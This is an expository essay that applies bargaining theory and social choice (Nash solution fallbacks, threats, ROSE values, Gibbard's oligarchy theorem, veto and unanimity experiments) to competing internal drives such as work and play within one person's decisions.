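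This holds for drives as well as people. If the woman's work and play drives compete for her free time, she may find that work mainly needs quiet mornings and play mainly needs company in the evenings. But London and Mohseni also claim that both parties' expected gains under the Nash solution rise. Their proof assumes that no party's Nash payoff falls when the feasible set grows and the disagreement point stays fixed, and the flat with the tennis court is a counterexample to that assumption.

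The claim can fail in their own model. Suppose a weekend has ten free morning hours and ten free evening hours, and six hours in either part of the day fully satisfy a drive for that part. With a fallback of nothing, an even split gives each drive five morning hours and five evening hours, or 83 percent satisfaction. The work drive then learns that it cares only about mornings, while the play drive learns that mornings account for 60 percent of what it cares about and evenings for 40 percent.

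Better bargains now exist for both. If work took five and a half morning hours and play had the rest of the weekend, work would be at 92 percent and play at 85. The Nash solution instead gives work six morning hours, which raises work to 100 percent but leaves play at 80, below where it was before they reflected. Judging the bargain in advance doesn't help either. If mornings and evenings were equally likely to have the opposite roles, play's expected satisfaction would still be 80 percent. London and Mohseni require satisfaction to keep rising with every extra hour, at a falling rate, but adjusting the curves slightly to meet this condition would hardly change these figures.

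The minimum share limits the loss, since play can't fall below 50 percent. If satisfaction rose in proportion to hours all the way to ten, an even split would give each drive exactly 50 percent to begin with, so neither could lose by refining its values. In the example with six hours, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does better for play, giving it four and three-quarter morning hours as well as the evenings, and both drives reach 87.5 percent.

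## Choosing the fallback when drives disagree

The Nash solution guarantees each drive a fraction of what it could gain over the disagreement point. If that point is bad for a drive, the drive can receive its full guaranteed fraction and still end up with very little.

Suppose the woman has one unit of free time to divide between work and play. Each drive's utility equals its share of the time, and the two have equal bargaining weights. If they fail to agree, work gets 0.5, play gets 0.1, and she wastes the other 0.4. The Nash solution divides the 0.4 equally, so work gets 0.7 and play gets 0.3. The second and third rows below show what happens if one drive can make disagreement worse for the other.

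| | Work's fallback | Play's fallback | Work gets | Play gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither interferes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Work cuts play's fallback | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Play cuts work's fallback | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

In the second row, play's guaranteed gain rises from 0.2 to 0.25 because it now has more to gain from an agreement, but its total share falls from 0.3 to 0.25. The Nash solution meets its guarantee in every row, so she can't use the guarantee to decide which row is fair.

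If work's fallback is *a* and play's is *b*, play's share is (1 + *b* − *a*)/2. Lowering work's fallback therefore helps play exactly as much as raising its own. That is no longer true when the weights differ. If play has weight *v*, its share is

(1 − *v*)*b* + *v*(1 − *a*).

With a weight of 0.1, play would get 0.14, 0.05 and 0.17 in the three rows. Any cut in play's own fallback reduces what it gets by nearly the same amount, while a cut in work's fallback increases it only slightly.

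### Candidates for the fallback

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, applies the Nash solution to rival moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that inside one mind there may be no fact about what happens if bargaining fails, because the theories don't actually bargain. They treat the disagreement point as something to choose, and look for a choice that leads to sensible decisions. They consider each theory's worst outcome, the result of following a single theory chosen at random, and a fixed outcome such as doing nothing.

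For drives, the status quo and open internal conflict are also candidates. Drives do sometimes fail to settle, and the woman can see what happens to her Saturdays when they don't. With equal weights and one unit of time, the five candidates might work out like this:

| Fallback | Work's and play's fallbacks | Work's and play's shares | Drives it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo after years of long hours | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.85 and 0.15 | Those that have done well so far |
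| Inaction | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Those that want nothing to happen |
| A random drive decides alone | 0.5 and 0.5 on average | 0.5 and 0.5 | Those with the best chance of selection |
| Each drive's worst outcome | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Those with no option they dread |
| Open conflict | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | Those that fight well or lose little by fighting |

Doing nothing seems a neutral fallback between work and play only because neither drive gets anything from it. If a rest drive bargains with work over a free day, and doing nothing means staying in bed, the fallback is already the best outcome for rest. No agreement can then make both drives better off, and work gets nothing.

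The third and fourth rows give the same result here, and a proof by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt implies that they always do when two parties have only two options. The two fallbacks give different results when there is a good compromise.

Suppose she has a free week and work has weight 0.7. A week at her desk is worth 1 to work and 0 to play, a week on the beach is worth 0 to work and 1 to play, and a conference by the sea is worth 0.7 to each. If the fallback is each drive's worst outcome, the Nash solution is the conference. If the fallback is instead to pick a drive at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, work's expected value is already 0.7, so the conference offers it no gain. The solution is then a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the conference and 40 percent of the desk, worth 0.82 to work and 0.42 to play. The random fallback counts work's weight twice, once in setting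 the fallback and again in dividing the gains.

Taking each drive's worst outcome has a different weakness, which an example of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt brings out. A grant-maker is unsure whether all sentient animals matter morally or only humans do, and has four proposals:

| Proposal | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
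| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Painful experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

Both theories rank the experiments below the cash, so the experiments shouldn't affect his decision, but they do if he gives the theories equal weight. Without the experiments, the worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease. With them, the worst outcomes are −50 and 0. Every other proposal is now such a large gain for the first theory that the differences among those gains hardly affect the product, and the solution becomes the cash. Adding the experiments as an option therefore leaves the first theory, which gives weight to rats' welfare, 5 worse off.

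Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to ignore dominated options when identifying the worst outcomes. Among drives, this precaution would matter most where the dominant drive controls deliberation. Without it, a dominant work drive could weaken play just by introducing a plan that would be terrible for play, such as ten years without a holiday, even if the plan wouldn't benefit work either.

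Using open conflict as the fallback can favour a minority drive, sometimes absurdly. Suppose the woman must choose between two options, work has 99 percent of the weight, and the difference between the options is worth 1 to each drive. Disagreement would leave play as well off as under its less favoured option, but work *D* worse off than under its less favoured option. The Nash solution then selects work's favourite with probability 0.99 − *D*/100. If *D* is 50, this probability is 49 percent, and once *D* reaches 99, the solution always selects play's favourite.

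Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this, but they aren't sure that real moral dilemmas ever meet it. It is easier to imagine drives that do. For example, a fear of public speaking may carry very little weight when she reflects on her values and still be able to ruin a lecture.

### Threats chosen in advance

A drive that can influence the fallback has a reason to do so before the bargaining starts. Nash modelled this in a second paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each party first commits to a threat. Each then learns the other's threat and demands a payoff. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they demanded. Otherwise, both must carry out their threats.

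Nash argued that two parties will reach the bargaining solution whose disagreement point is what happens if both carry out their threats. Each party therefore chooses its threat for its effect on that solution, and neither carries out its threat if they reach an agreement.

In the example, each drive has one possible threat. Work can cut play's fallback by 0.1, and play can cut work's by 0.3. The table gives work's share first.

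| | Play makes no threat | Play threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Work makes no threat | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Work threatens | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

Each drive does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten and end up at 0.6 and 0.4. Play gains from the exchange of threats because it can do more damage. A drive that has little to lose and is good at disruption would do well under Nash's model, as long as its bargaining weight is high enough.

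A drive can gain from making a threat even if carrying it out would hurt that drive. Suppose play can spoil work's time only by giving up its own 0.1. If work makes no threat, work's fallback is 0.2 and play's is 0, and play gets 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it would get without the threat. With equal weights, a drive gains from any threat that would hurt the other drive more than itself. But if play has a weight of 0.1, the same threat lowers its share from 0.14 to 0.08. Play then gains only if the threat would hurt work more than nine times as much as it would hurt play. Work, with a weight of 0.9, gains from any threat that would hurt it less than nine times as much as it would hurt play. Nash's model with unequal weights therefore helps the dominant drive in two ways, since its threats move the settlement further and it can gain from threats that would hurt it more.

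### Whether drives can threaten

In Nash's model, the parties can bind themselves to carry out their threats, but nothing enforces such commitments between drives in one person's head. If a play drive spoils the evening to punish work after the two have failed to agree, it also spoils its own evening, and by then it has nothing to gain. Making a threat also requires some foresight, and the other drive has to understand what would make the trouble stop. Ambition may be capable of this, since it plans years ahead, but tiredness seems unlikely to be.

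But a drive can shift the fallback without planning to. Suppose the woman takes the afternoon off whenever she is too miserable to concentrate. The time off rewards the misery, which may then arrive earlier the next week. After a few months, work's fallback has dropped, as it would have if play had made a deliberate threat.

Anger also makes up for the missing umpire, because an angry drive may obstruct even when it has nothing further to gain. Suppose resentment lets play cut work's fallback to 0.2, and play gets satisfaction worth 0.1 from doing so. Play's fallback then rises to 0.2, and its share under the Nash solution rises from 0.3 to 0.5. But if the drives still fail to agree, work and play together get only 0.3 units of time instead of 0.6. A woman who has trained herself into resentment also can't be sure that the resentment will stop when she concedes.

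Some obstruction isn't a threat. If she is too exhausted to work after a sixty-hour week, and would be just as exhausted if nothing about her timetable could change, then her exhaustion is part of what happens without an agreement. A rule that discounts threats should still take account of it. If she becomes listless only when a concession is possible, the listlessness is working as a threat. She may find it hard to tell the two apart from the inside.

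### Giving each drive its own share

Another approach fixes the fallback by ownership, so that no drive can take away what another would have without an agreement. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, do this for moral theories, developing Plant's earlier proposal, internal bargaining. Someone who is 60 percent confident in one theory and 40 percent confident in another gives them control of matching shares of her resources. The disagreement point is what happens if she spends each share as its theory recommends, and the theories make a deal only if both gain.

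A donor who is torn between deworming pills abroad and soup kitchens at home then divides her money in those proportions, since no trade between the two theories would benefit both. Each cause is sure to get some of the money, whereas choosing a theory at random would give it only a chance of getting any. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had objected that if utility is linear in money, the Nash solution ranks splitting a donation and tossing a weighted coin for the whole of it equally. People who are drawn to splitting would rarely be just as happy with the coin toss.

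Even when each theory owns a share of the budget, spending under one can undo the effects of spending under the other. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who gives equal credence to a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If each theory controls half the donation, one half funds a fertility programme, the other funds a contraception programme, and the two cancel out. Under each theory, spending the whole donation on its own favourite cause is worth 10, spending it all on the other's is worth −10, and spending it all on mosquito nets is worth 3. The Nash solution puts the whole donation into nets.

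Now suppose she is 60 percent confident that more births are good. Without a deal, that theory gets 2 and the other gets −2. The Nash solution then puts about 12 percent of the money into fertility and 88 percent into nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the version with equal bargaining weights, so her confidence affects the result only through the fallback and isn't counted twice.

This is hard to apply to drives. A person's credence in a moral theory is a reason to give that theory influence, but the strength of a drive is what a protection for minority drives is meant to limit. If ownership were allocated by strength, a dominant drive would own nearly everything before the bargaining began. Equal ownership avoids this, but the result then depends on who draws up the list of drives.

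Some choices, such as whether to move abroad, can't be divided. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the person's credence in that theory. Before the draw, the theories can agree on what each will do if it wins.

How much those tickets are worth depends on how many decisions the parties settle together. Suppose she must decide whether to accept a promotion and whether to go on a yearly trip with friends. Work cares a lot about the promotion and would slightly prefer to skip the trip. Play cares a lot about the trip and would slightly prefer to turn down the promotion. A similar case in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt supplies the numbers:

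| | Value to work | Value to play |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion, no trip | 10 | −10 |
| Promotion and trip | 9 | 9 |
| Neither | −9 | −9 |
| Trip, no promotion | −10 | 10 |

If the drives have equal weights and bargain over each decision separately, neither has anything to trade, so the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each decision. Each drive's expected payoff is then 0. If they bargain over both decisions at once, she takes the promotion and goes on the trip, which is worth 9 to each drive.

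Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, and think any boundary that leaves out some of a life's decisions is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should bargain over all the plans she can decide on now, which cover both of these decisions but not the rest of her life. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt counted the problem against bargaining. In the abstract of the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they leave open whether bargaining or maximising expected choiceworthiness is better.

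### Votes and extreme positions

A parliament can fall back on the same lottery. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an imaginary parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. This is random-ballot voting, since drawing one ballot at random gives the same probabilities.

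If one theory had 51 of 100 delegates, they could ignore the other 49 under majority rule. A random ballot gives each delegate a 1 percent chance of deciding the outcome, so the majority has a reason to offer even a single delegate something in exchange for a vote.

In Newberry and Ord's main example, a diner called Kira gives 40 percent credence to a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pork pie. She splits the rest among three theories that forbid the pie, two of which, with a combined 50 percent, permit linguine with clams. No theory strongly objects to lentil curry, though few delegates would choose it first. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry through bargaining, whereas Kira would order the pie if she followed her favourite theory.

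A real lottery could still select an option that almost every delegate detests. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain as if a random ballot will decide, but then choose the option with the most votes. They acknowledge that members of a real parliament would eventually realize this, but stipulate that the imaginary delegates never do.

Such a secret would be hard to keep from drives that share a memory. After a year of Saturdays, a dominant drive would have learned that it wins every vote and would have no reason to go on making concessions. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a similar rule for their lottery tickets. Under that rule, if the parties find no compromise, the theory with the best chance wins, so a minority gets nothing from its tickets.

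Random-ballot voting also rewards extreme opening positions, because the fallback is a random draw from the votes the drives would cast without a deal. Suppose the work drive would like the woman to spend 70 percent of her free time on work, the play drive would like 30 percent, and each drive's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. If the drives have equal votes and vote sincerely, the fallback is an even chance of 70 or 30 percent, and the Nash solution is 50 percent.

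| Work's position | Play's position | Agreed share for work |
|---|---|---|
| Wants 70% and would vote for it | Wants 30% and would vote for it | 50% |
| Wants 70% but would vote for 100% | Wants 30% and would vote for it | about 55% |
| Has come to want 100% | Wants 30% and would vote for it | 65% |
| Has come to want 100% | Has come to want 0% | 50% |

In the second row, work is only bluffing about what it wants, and gains about five points. In the third, its preferences have really changed, and it gains fifteen. A work drive that originally wanted 70 percent gets much closer to 70 by becoming a drive that wants everything. Play has the same incentive, and if both act on it, they return to an even split. Each is then much less satisfied with that split than before, and would lose about six times as much, by its own new standard, if they failed to agree.

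Newberry and Ord suggest they could stipulate away any incentive for delegates to misrepresent their preferences. This would deal with the second row but not the third, because that drive is reporting its preferences truthfully. A person who reflects for years gives her drives time to change in this way, particularly if her settlements keep rewarding whichever drive has become more extreme.

### Rules that discount threats

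Bargaining theorists have tried to reduce the influence of threats by changing the bargaining solution. They want to avoid the dependence on threats found in solutions such as the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that in the games that determine CoCo payoffs, each side maximises its own utility minus the other side's. Each party receives half of the highest total utility they can achieve together, adjusted up or down by half the difference between their payoffs in that game.

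In the example, with both threats available, the fight leaves work with 0.2 and play with 0, so work's share is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, the same as in Nash's model. A drive with a more harmful threat against the other gets a larger share, even if it would gain nothing from carrying out the threat.

ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) values are a proposed replacement. If work moves first and play responds in whatever way is best for itself, work can offer play just enough to make it cooperate and keep everything else. ROSE values average this result with the result when play moves first. With fallbacks of 0.5 for work and 0.1 for play, work could take 0.9 by moving first, and play could take 0.5. The averages are 0.7 for work and 0.3 for play, the same as under the Nash solution.

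Suppose the work drive gains the power to make the play drive miserable, and would use it whatever play did. This doesn't change the ROSE value, because the misery lowers what play gets from cooperating and from refusing by the same amount. Under CoCo, the same power would increase work's share.

A threat to punish only refusal still affects the ROSE value. If work can cut play's fallback to 0, it could take the whole unit by moving first, and the averages become 0.75 for work and 0.25 for play. Suppose a refusal would also leave play with guilt as bad as losing *g* units of time. The Nash solution then gives work 0.75 + *g*/2, so play has nothing left once *g* reaches 0.5. The ROSE value still gives play 0.25 however bad the guilt, because work can take at most the whole unit when it moves first, and play still gets a turn to move first. If both drives had terrible threats, each could take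 the whole unit by moving first, so they would split it evenly.

ROSE values therefore limit what threats can achieve without making them useless. But when the available outcomes don't lie on a straight line, one bargaining problem can have several ROSE solutions, and the drives would have to bargain over which to use.

### When obstruction no longer counts

A stricter rule would ignore every threat and use the fallbacks of 0.5 and 0.1. This protects play from work's threat but also removes play's own threat, so play gets 0.3 instead of the 0.4 it gets when both threats count. A minority drive's only influence over her plans may be its ability to spoil them, as in Critch's example of the neglected friendships that end in burnout, and a rule that ignores obstruction removes that influence.

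Who decides what counts as a threat matters even more. A dominant drive that controls deliberation could describe play's obstruction as laziness and its own as discipline. If she then discounts only play's threat, play gets 0.25, the same as when only work makes a threat and less than under any other combination. Like a veto, a rule that forbids new threats would preserve the results of old ones, such as the years of guilt that may have left play's fallback as low as 0.1.

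Leaving obstruction out of a rule also doesn't prevent it. If the woman plans to give work 0.7 of her time and play really can reduce this to 0.2, the plan will fail unless she has some way to stop play from obstructing it. Where the obstruction comes from exhaustion, she has to include it in the fallback, since no rule will make her less tired.

In this example, a better starting point protects play best. If each drive owned half of her free time and neither could interfere with the other's half, play would get 0.5, whereas threatening to cut work's fallback to 0.2 would have won it at most 0.45.

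## What protection costs in decisiveness

If each drive owned half of the woman's free time, she could plan a Saturday without the drives having to agree. But she can't divide a decision to move abroad or give up a career between them. For such decisions, any protection has to come from the rule that combines the drives' preferences. In a paper he wrote in 1969–70 and published decades later, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that each rule in a large class either ignores some drives or often fails to decide.

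### Gibbard's theorem

Suppose each drive ranks at least three options, with ties allowed, and a rule turns the drives' rankings into a preference for the whole person. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, keeps most of the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever the drives' rankings are.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every drive prefers one option to another, so does the whole.
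- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the whole's preference between two options depends only on how the drives rank those two. (Nash's axiom of the same name is a different condition.)
- **Completeness:** the whole ranks every pair of options or treats them as equally good.

Arrow also required the whole's preferences to be fully transitive. Gibbard requires this only of strict preferences, so the whole may be indifferent between A and B and between B and C but still prefer A to C. He proves that every such rule has an oligarchy, a single group of drives that decides whenever its members agree. If any two of them disagree about a pair of options, the whole is indifferent between those options.

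The proof uses decisive sets. A set of drives is decisive if the whole prefers one option to another whenever every drive in the set does. The proof first shows that if a set gets its way on one pair of options when all the other drives oppose it, it gets its way on every pair.

Now suppose that work and play together are decisive, and so are play and rest. The woman can move abroad, move to another town or stay at home, and her drives rank these as follows:

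| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Home | Abroad | Town |
| Play | Abroad | Town | Home |
| Rest | Town | Home | Abroad |

Work and play both prefer abroad to town, so the whole does too. Play and rest both prefer town to home, so the whole does too. By transitivity, the whole prefers abroad to home, although play is the only drive that does. Play is therefore decisive by itself. As *Arrovian juntas* explains, the overlap of two decisive sets is always decisive, so there is a smallest decisive set, the oligarchy, contained in all the others.

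Each member of the oligarchy has a veto. Suppose instead that the drive for rest is a member and prefers home to abroad, but the whole prefers abroad to home. Suppose also that the drive for rest ranks the town between these two, and every other drive ranks the town first. Every drive then prefers the town to abroad, so the whole does too, and it therefore prefers the town to home. Only the drive for rest opposes this, so the other drives must form a decisive set without it. That is impossible because every decisive set contains every member of the oligarchy.

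If the rule treats all drives alike, the oligarchy has to include all of them. Every drive then has a veto, and the whole has no preference between any two options the drives disagree on. In Gibbard's words, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy". A smaller oligarchy would reach decisions more often but leave the drives outside it unprotected.

*Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016) describes a related theorem by John Weymark, who keeps full transitivity but drops completeness. He again finds an oligarchy, but when its members disagree, the options are left unranked instead of tied. If a rule satisfies both conditions, the oligarchy has only one member, who is Arrow's dictator.

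Weakening the other conditions doesn't help much. Blair and Pollak (1982) require only that the whole's preferences contain no cycles. When there are more options than individuals, some individual can still veto some pairs of options, and the share of pairs that some individual can veto approaches 100 percent as the number of options grows. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) weakens independence but keeps transitivity, and with at least four options it still finds a group whose members all have vetoes.

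Duddy and Piggins suggest treating the whole's preference as a matter of degree. If four of five drives prefer moving abroad, it is 0.8 true that the whole prefers it. The fifth drive can keep the degree below 1 but can't reduce it to 0. This describes the conflict better than calling the options tied, but the woman must still decide what degree is enough to act on. Acting on any degree above 0.5 is majority rule, and waiting for 1 gives every drive its veto back.

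The weighted sum and the Nash solution escape Gibbard's theorem because they use the strength of preferences as well as the rankings. In a companion paper, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) traces Arrow's result mainly to independence and "fixity", the requirement that one preference relation determine the choice whatever options are available. Nash's rule satisfies fixity as long as the disagreement point stays the same, because it ranks options by the same product whatever else is available. But it violates Arrow's independence condition, because its ranking of two options depends on more than how the drives rank those two.

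### Finding a change that suits every drive

Even if the drives disagree about most pairs of options, they may all prefer some change to the status quo. How long it takes to find such a change depends partly on the number of drives. If each of *n* drives independently favours half of all proposed changes, they all approve a given proposal with probability 1/2ⁿ. This is 25 percent for two drives, about 3 percent for five and 0.1 percent for ten. An agent with five drives would consider 32 proposals on average to find one that passes.

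But a high rate of refusal doesn't mean that agreement is impossible. Suppose she can make small changes along several dimensions, such as her working hours, the distance to her office and the number of evenings she spends with friends. Each drive has a direction in which it would most like to move, and it gains from any small step less than 90 degrees away from that direction. In 1962 the mathematician J. G. Wendel proved a theorem that gives the probability that at least one step benefits every drive. If *n* drives have independent random directions in *d* dimensions, with opposite directions equally likely, the probability is

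[C(*n* − 1, 0) + C(*n* − 1, 1) + … + C(*n* − 1, *d* − 1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(*n* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n* − 1.

Suppose, for example, that there are ten drives in two dimensions. For each drive, a line through the agent's present position separates the steps that benefit it from those that harm it. The ten lines cut the plane into 20 sectors, each with a different one of the 1,024 possible patterns of gains and losses. Each drive is equally likely to gain on either side of its line, so the probability that one of the sectors benefits all ten drives is 20/1,024, or about 2 percent. In more dimensions there are more regions, so more of the possible patterns occur.

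| Dimensions | Chance that some small change benefits all ten drives | Average share of changes that do, when any does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 9% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.1% |

With ten dimensions, some available change is certain to benefit every drive, but only about one random proposal in a thousand will. Vetoes therefore slow her down largely because she has to search for acceptable proposals. She can shorten the search if she learns which direction each drive favours, instead of only whether it accepts a particular plan. With ten drives and ten dimensions, she could then find a suitable step by solving ten linear equations.

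Real drives don't have random directions. On a Saturday with no wasted hours, work and play favor exactly opposite changes, so no small change benefits both, however many other drives there are. Adding dimensions helps only if the drives weight them differently, as when the promotion mattered most to work and the trip mattered most to play. If the dominant drive directs the search, it also has little reason to look for the changes that help the others most.

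### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold would save time but allow the whole to override some drives. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They consider someone who must choose a voting rule before knowing which side she will be on in later votes. The "external costs" of a rule are what she expects to lose from decisions that go against her, and its "decision costs" are the time and effort needed to reach agreement. As the required number of votes rises, decision costs rise and external costs fall, reaching zero under unanimity. The best rule minimises the sum of the two.

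Suppose five drives each favour a proposal half the time. The woman considers one new proposal each evening until one passes. Being overridden is as bad for a drive as 40 wasted evenings, or 200 if the stakes are higher. The last two columns below give a drive's expected total loss in evenings.

| Votes required | Evenings until a proposal passes | Chance that the others override a given drive | Total cost if a defeat costs 40 | Total cost if a defeat costs 200 |
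|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 48% | 20.4 | 97.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 42% | 18.2 | 85.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 31% | 14.5 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 17% | 12.0 | 38.7 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 0% | 32.0 | 32.0 |

Four votes is the best threshold when a defeat is as bad as losing 40 evenings. Unanimity is best only when a defeat is worse than losing 160. She might therefore allow vetoes on whether to have children but not on where to spend a weekend.

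This calculation treats every drive as equally likely to lose, which isn't true of a minority drive. Suppose four of the drives always agree with one another and the fifth favours half of all proposals independently of them. If four votes are enough, a proposal passes after two evenings on average and has a 50 percent chance of overriding the fifth drive. Counting each defeat as 40 evenings, the fifth drive's expected loss is 22 evenings. Under unanimity, a proposal takes four evenings on average, so the fifth drive's expected loss falls to 4 evenings, while that of each other drive rises from 2 to 4. Unanimity takes much less time here than with five independent drives because there are effectively only two parties.

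The example also assumes that a drive accepts any proposal it likes. Buchanan and Tullock expected people with vetoes to refuse good proposals in the hope of a larger share, so a unanimity rule would reward stubbornness. They thought that in large groups the cost of bargaining might approach infinity.

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg discuss Guttman's objection that unanimity blocks projects that would greatly benefit a majority and slightly harm a minority. They reply that if the benefits outweigh the harm, some version of the project would compensate the minority enough for everyone to accept it. Compensation is harder between drives because they have no money to pay each other. The drive to work can compensate the drive to play with free evenings, but there may be no way to compensate a wish to live near one's parents for a move abroad.

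A lack of compensation can also prevent useful experiments. *Policy Experimentation in Committees* models a committee that repeatedly chooses between a risky reform and a safe alternative. Even a little redistribution makes the best pattern of experimentation possible if no member has a veto, but when some members have vetoes, that pattern is possible only with enough redistribution.

### Delay in laboratory groups

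Miller and Vanberg tested whether people with vetoes become more stubborn. They recruited 48 Oxford students to divide £20 in groups of three. In each round, every student proposed a division, all three voted on each proposal, and the computer chose one proposal at random to count. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10 percent and the group tried again. Half the students used majority rule and half used unanimity, and each student took part in 15 negotiations with changing partners.

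Under majority rule, 87 percent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70 percent under unanimity. This was partly because unanimity requires one more yes vote, but students also rejected low offers more often under it. The standard theory predicts that a student will accept an offer of about 30 percent of the money, since that is what she can expect from another round. Students rejected 64 percent of offers at that level under unanimity, but only 48 percent under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that someone who refuses an offer under majority rule risks getting nothing in the next round, whereas someone with a veto can safely wait for a better offer. For offers above 31 percent, the voting rule made no significant difference to how often students accepted.

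The delay was a fairly small loss compared with the protection. Each first-round failure cost a group £2, so the extra failures under unanimity would cost about 34 pence per negotiation on average. In the last ten negotiations, more than three quarters of the proposals under majority rule gave one student nothing, while almost every proposal under unanimity gave each student at least 30 percent. A woman whose job offer expires on Friday would lose much more from delay.

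In a later experiment, reported in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), Miller and Vanberg found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority and unanimity rule. Unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in both small and large groups. They had expected this difference to be greater in large groups, but it was not.

When people can choose the voting threshold, they seem to avoid unanimity. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) put 85 people into groups of five. In each of nine rounds, a group first decided how many votes it would require, then chose a point on a grid. Each member started a round with $30 and lost more the farther the chosen point was from their own ideal point. Collecting each vote also cost money. No group chose to require unanimity. Members wanted to require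 2.18 votes on average when the cost of votes was high and the cost of distance was low, and 3.66 when this was reversed. Buchanan and Tullock had predicted this pattern.

Groups with lower thresholds also earned more, partly because the experimenters charged for every vote collected. Members had little reason to want a veto, since everyone got nothing in a round if the group failed to agree. A minority drive has more reason to want one if the status quo is tolerable, because it then has more to protect.

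Giving a veto to only one member, by contrast, favors that member over the others. Winter proved in *Voting and Vetoing* (1996) that members without a veto get nothing in any equilibrium of his bargaining model. Kagel, Sung and Winter tested the model in *Veto power in committees* (2010), using groups of three in which a majority had to approve a division and one member could block it. After each failure to agree, the sum shrank by 5 percent in some groups and by 50 percent in others. The member with the veto got a larger share than the others, whether or not they had proposed the division, and these groups took longer to agree than groups without a veto.

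The dissertation abstract for *Essays on veto bargaining games* (2007) reports experiments with the same two rates of shrinkage. Members without a veto were the most willing to compromise, followed by members of ordinary committees and then members with a veto. The veto gave its holder excessive power when combined with the right to make proposals, and the abstract suggests limiting veto-holders' right to chair committees. So if the woman's work drive already controls which plans she considers, it would be a mistake to give that drive the only veto.

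Groups are imperfect evidence about one mind. The students negotiated over money that each could keep, while a person's drives share her time and energy. The experimenters made delay equally expensive for everyone, but in one person delay often favours whichever drive the status quo already satisfies. A student can also refuse an offer because she expects a better one, and it isn't clear that tiredness or a wish for company can hold out for that reason. Drives that can't plan ahead might cause less strategic delay, though the woman would still need all of them to accept. Studies of how individuals put off hard choices are more direct evidence.

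### Rules that decide more often

A drive may dislike a plan without needing to block it, so voting no can be kept separate from vetoing. Under majority rule with veto power, a proposal passes if most members vote for it and nobody vetoes it. Suppose each of five drives independently favours half of all proposals, mildly dislikes 40 percent and finds 10 percent intolerable. If drives veto only what they find intolerable, about 36 percent of proposals pass, compared with 3 percent under unanimity. A minority drive gives up its protection against small losses, which could add up over many decisions. It also has a reason to treat every loss as intolerable.

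Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) found in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* that this rule performed better than unanimity. But they studied how well groups combine information, so their result doesn't show that drives with opposed interests would use their vetoes sparingly.

Requiring a supermajority of four votes out of five, instead of all five, raises the pass rate from 3 to 19 percent. However, a drive that is often alone loses its floor entirely, and the whole may also lose its protection against cycles. Suppose the first drive ranks five plans A, B, C, D, E, the second ranks them B, C, D, E, A, and each remaining drive shifts the order by one more place. Four drives then prefer A to B, four prefer B to C, and so on until four prefer E to A. Starting from E, she could move to D, C, B, A and back to E, with four votes for every change.

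She could prevent such cycles by keeping a record and refusing any vote that contradicts earlier ones, but then the order of the votes matters. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, give an example with simple majorities. Three drives rank four plans, from best to worst, as ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. If the first three votes are on D against A, A against B, and B against C, then D beats A, A beats B, and B beats C, each by two votes to one. The record then implies that D is better than C, although all three drives prefer C. Such a reversal can't happen with only three plans.

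She could set a deadline of ten evenings to find a change that all five drives accept, and otherwise follow a default. If each proposal has a one-in-32 chance of passing, she has about a 27 percent chance of finding an acceptable one in time. If the default is the status quo, each drive keeps its floor and gives up only the improvements that a longer search would have found. With any other default, each drive's floor becomes whatever that default gives it. If the default were a day of all work, the work drive could refuse every offer until time ran out. If it were a random ballot, the minority drive would at least have a chance of getting its choice.

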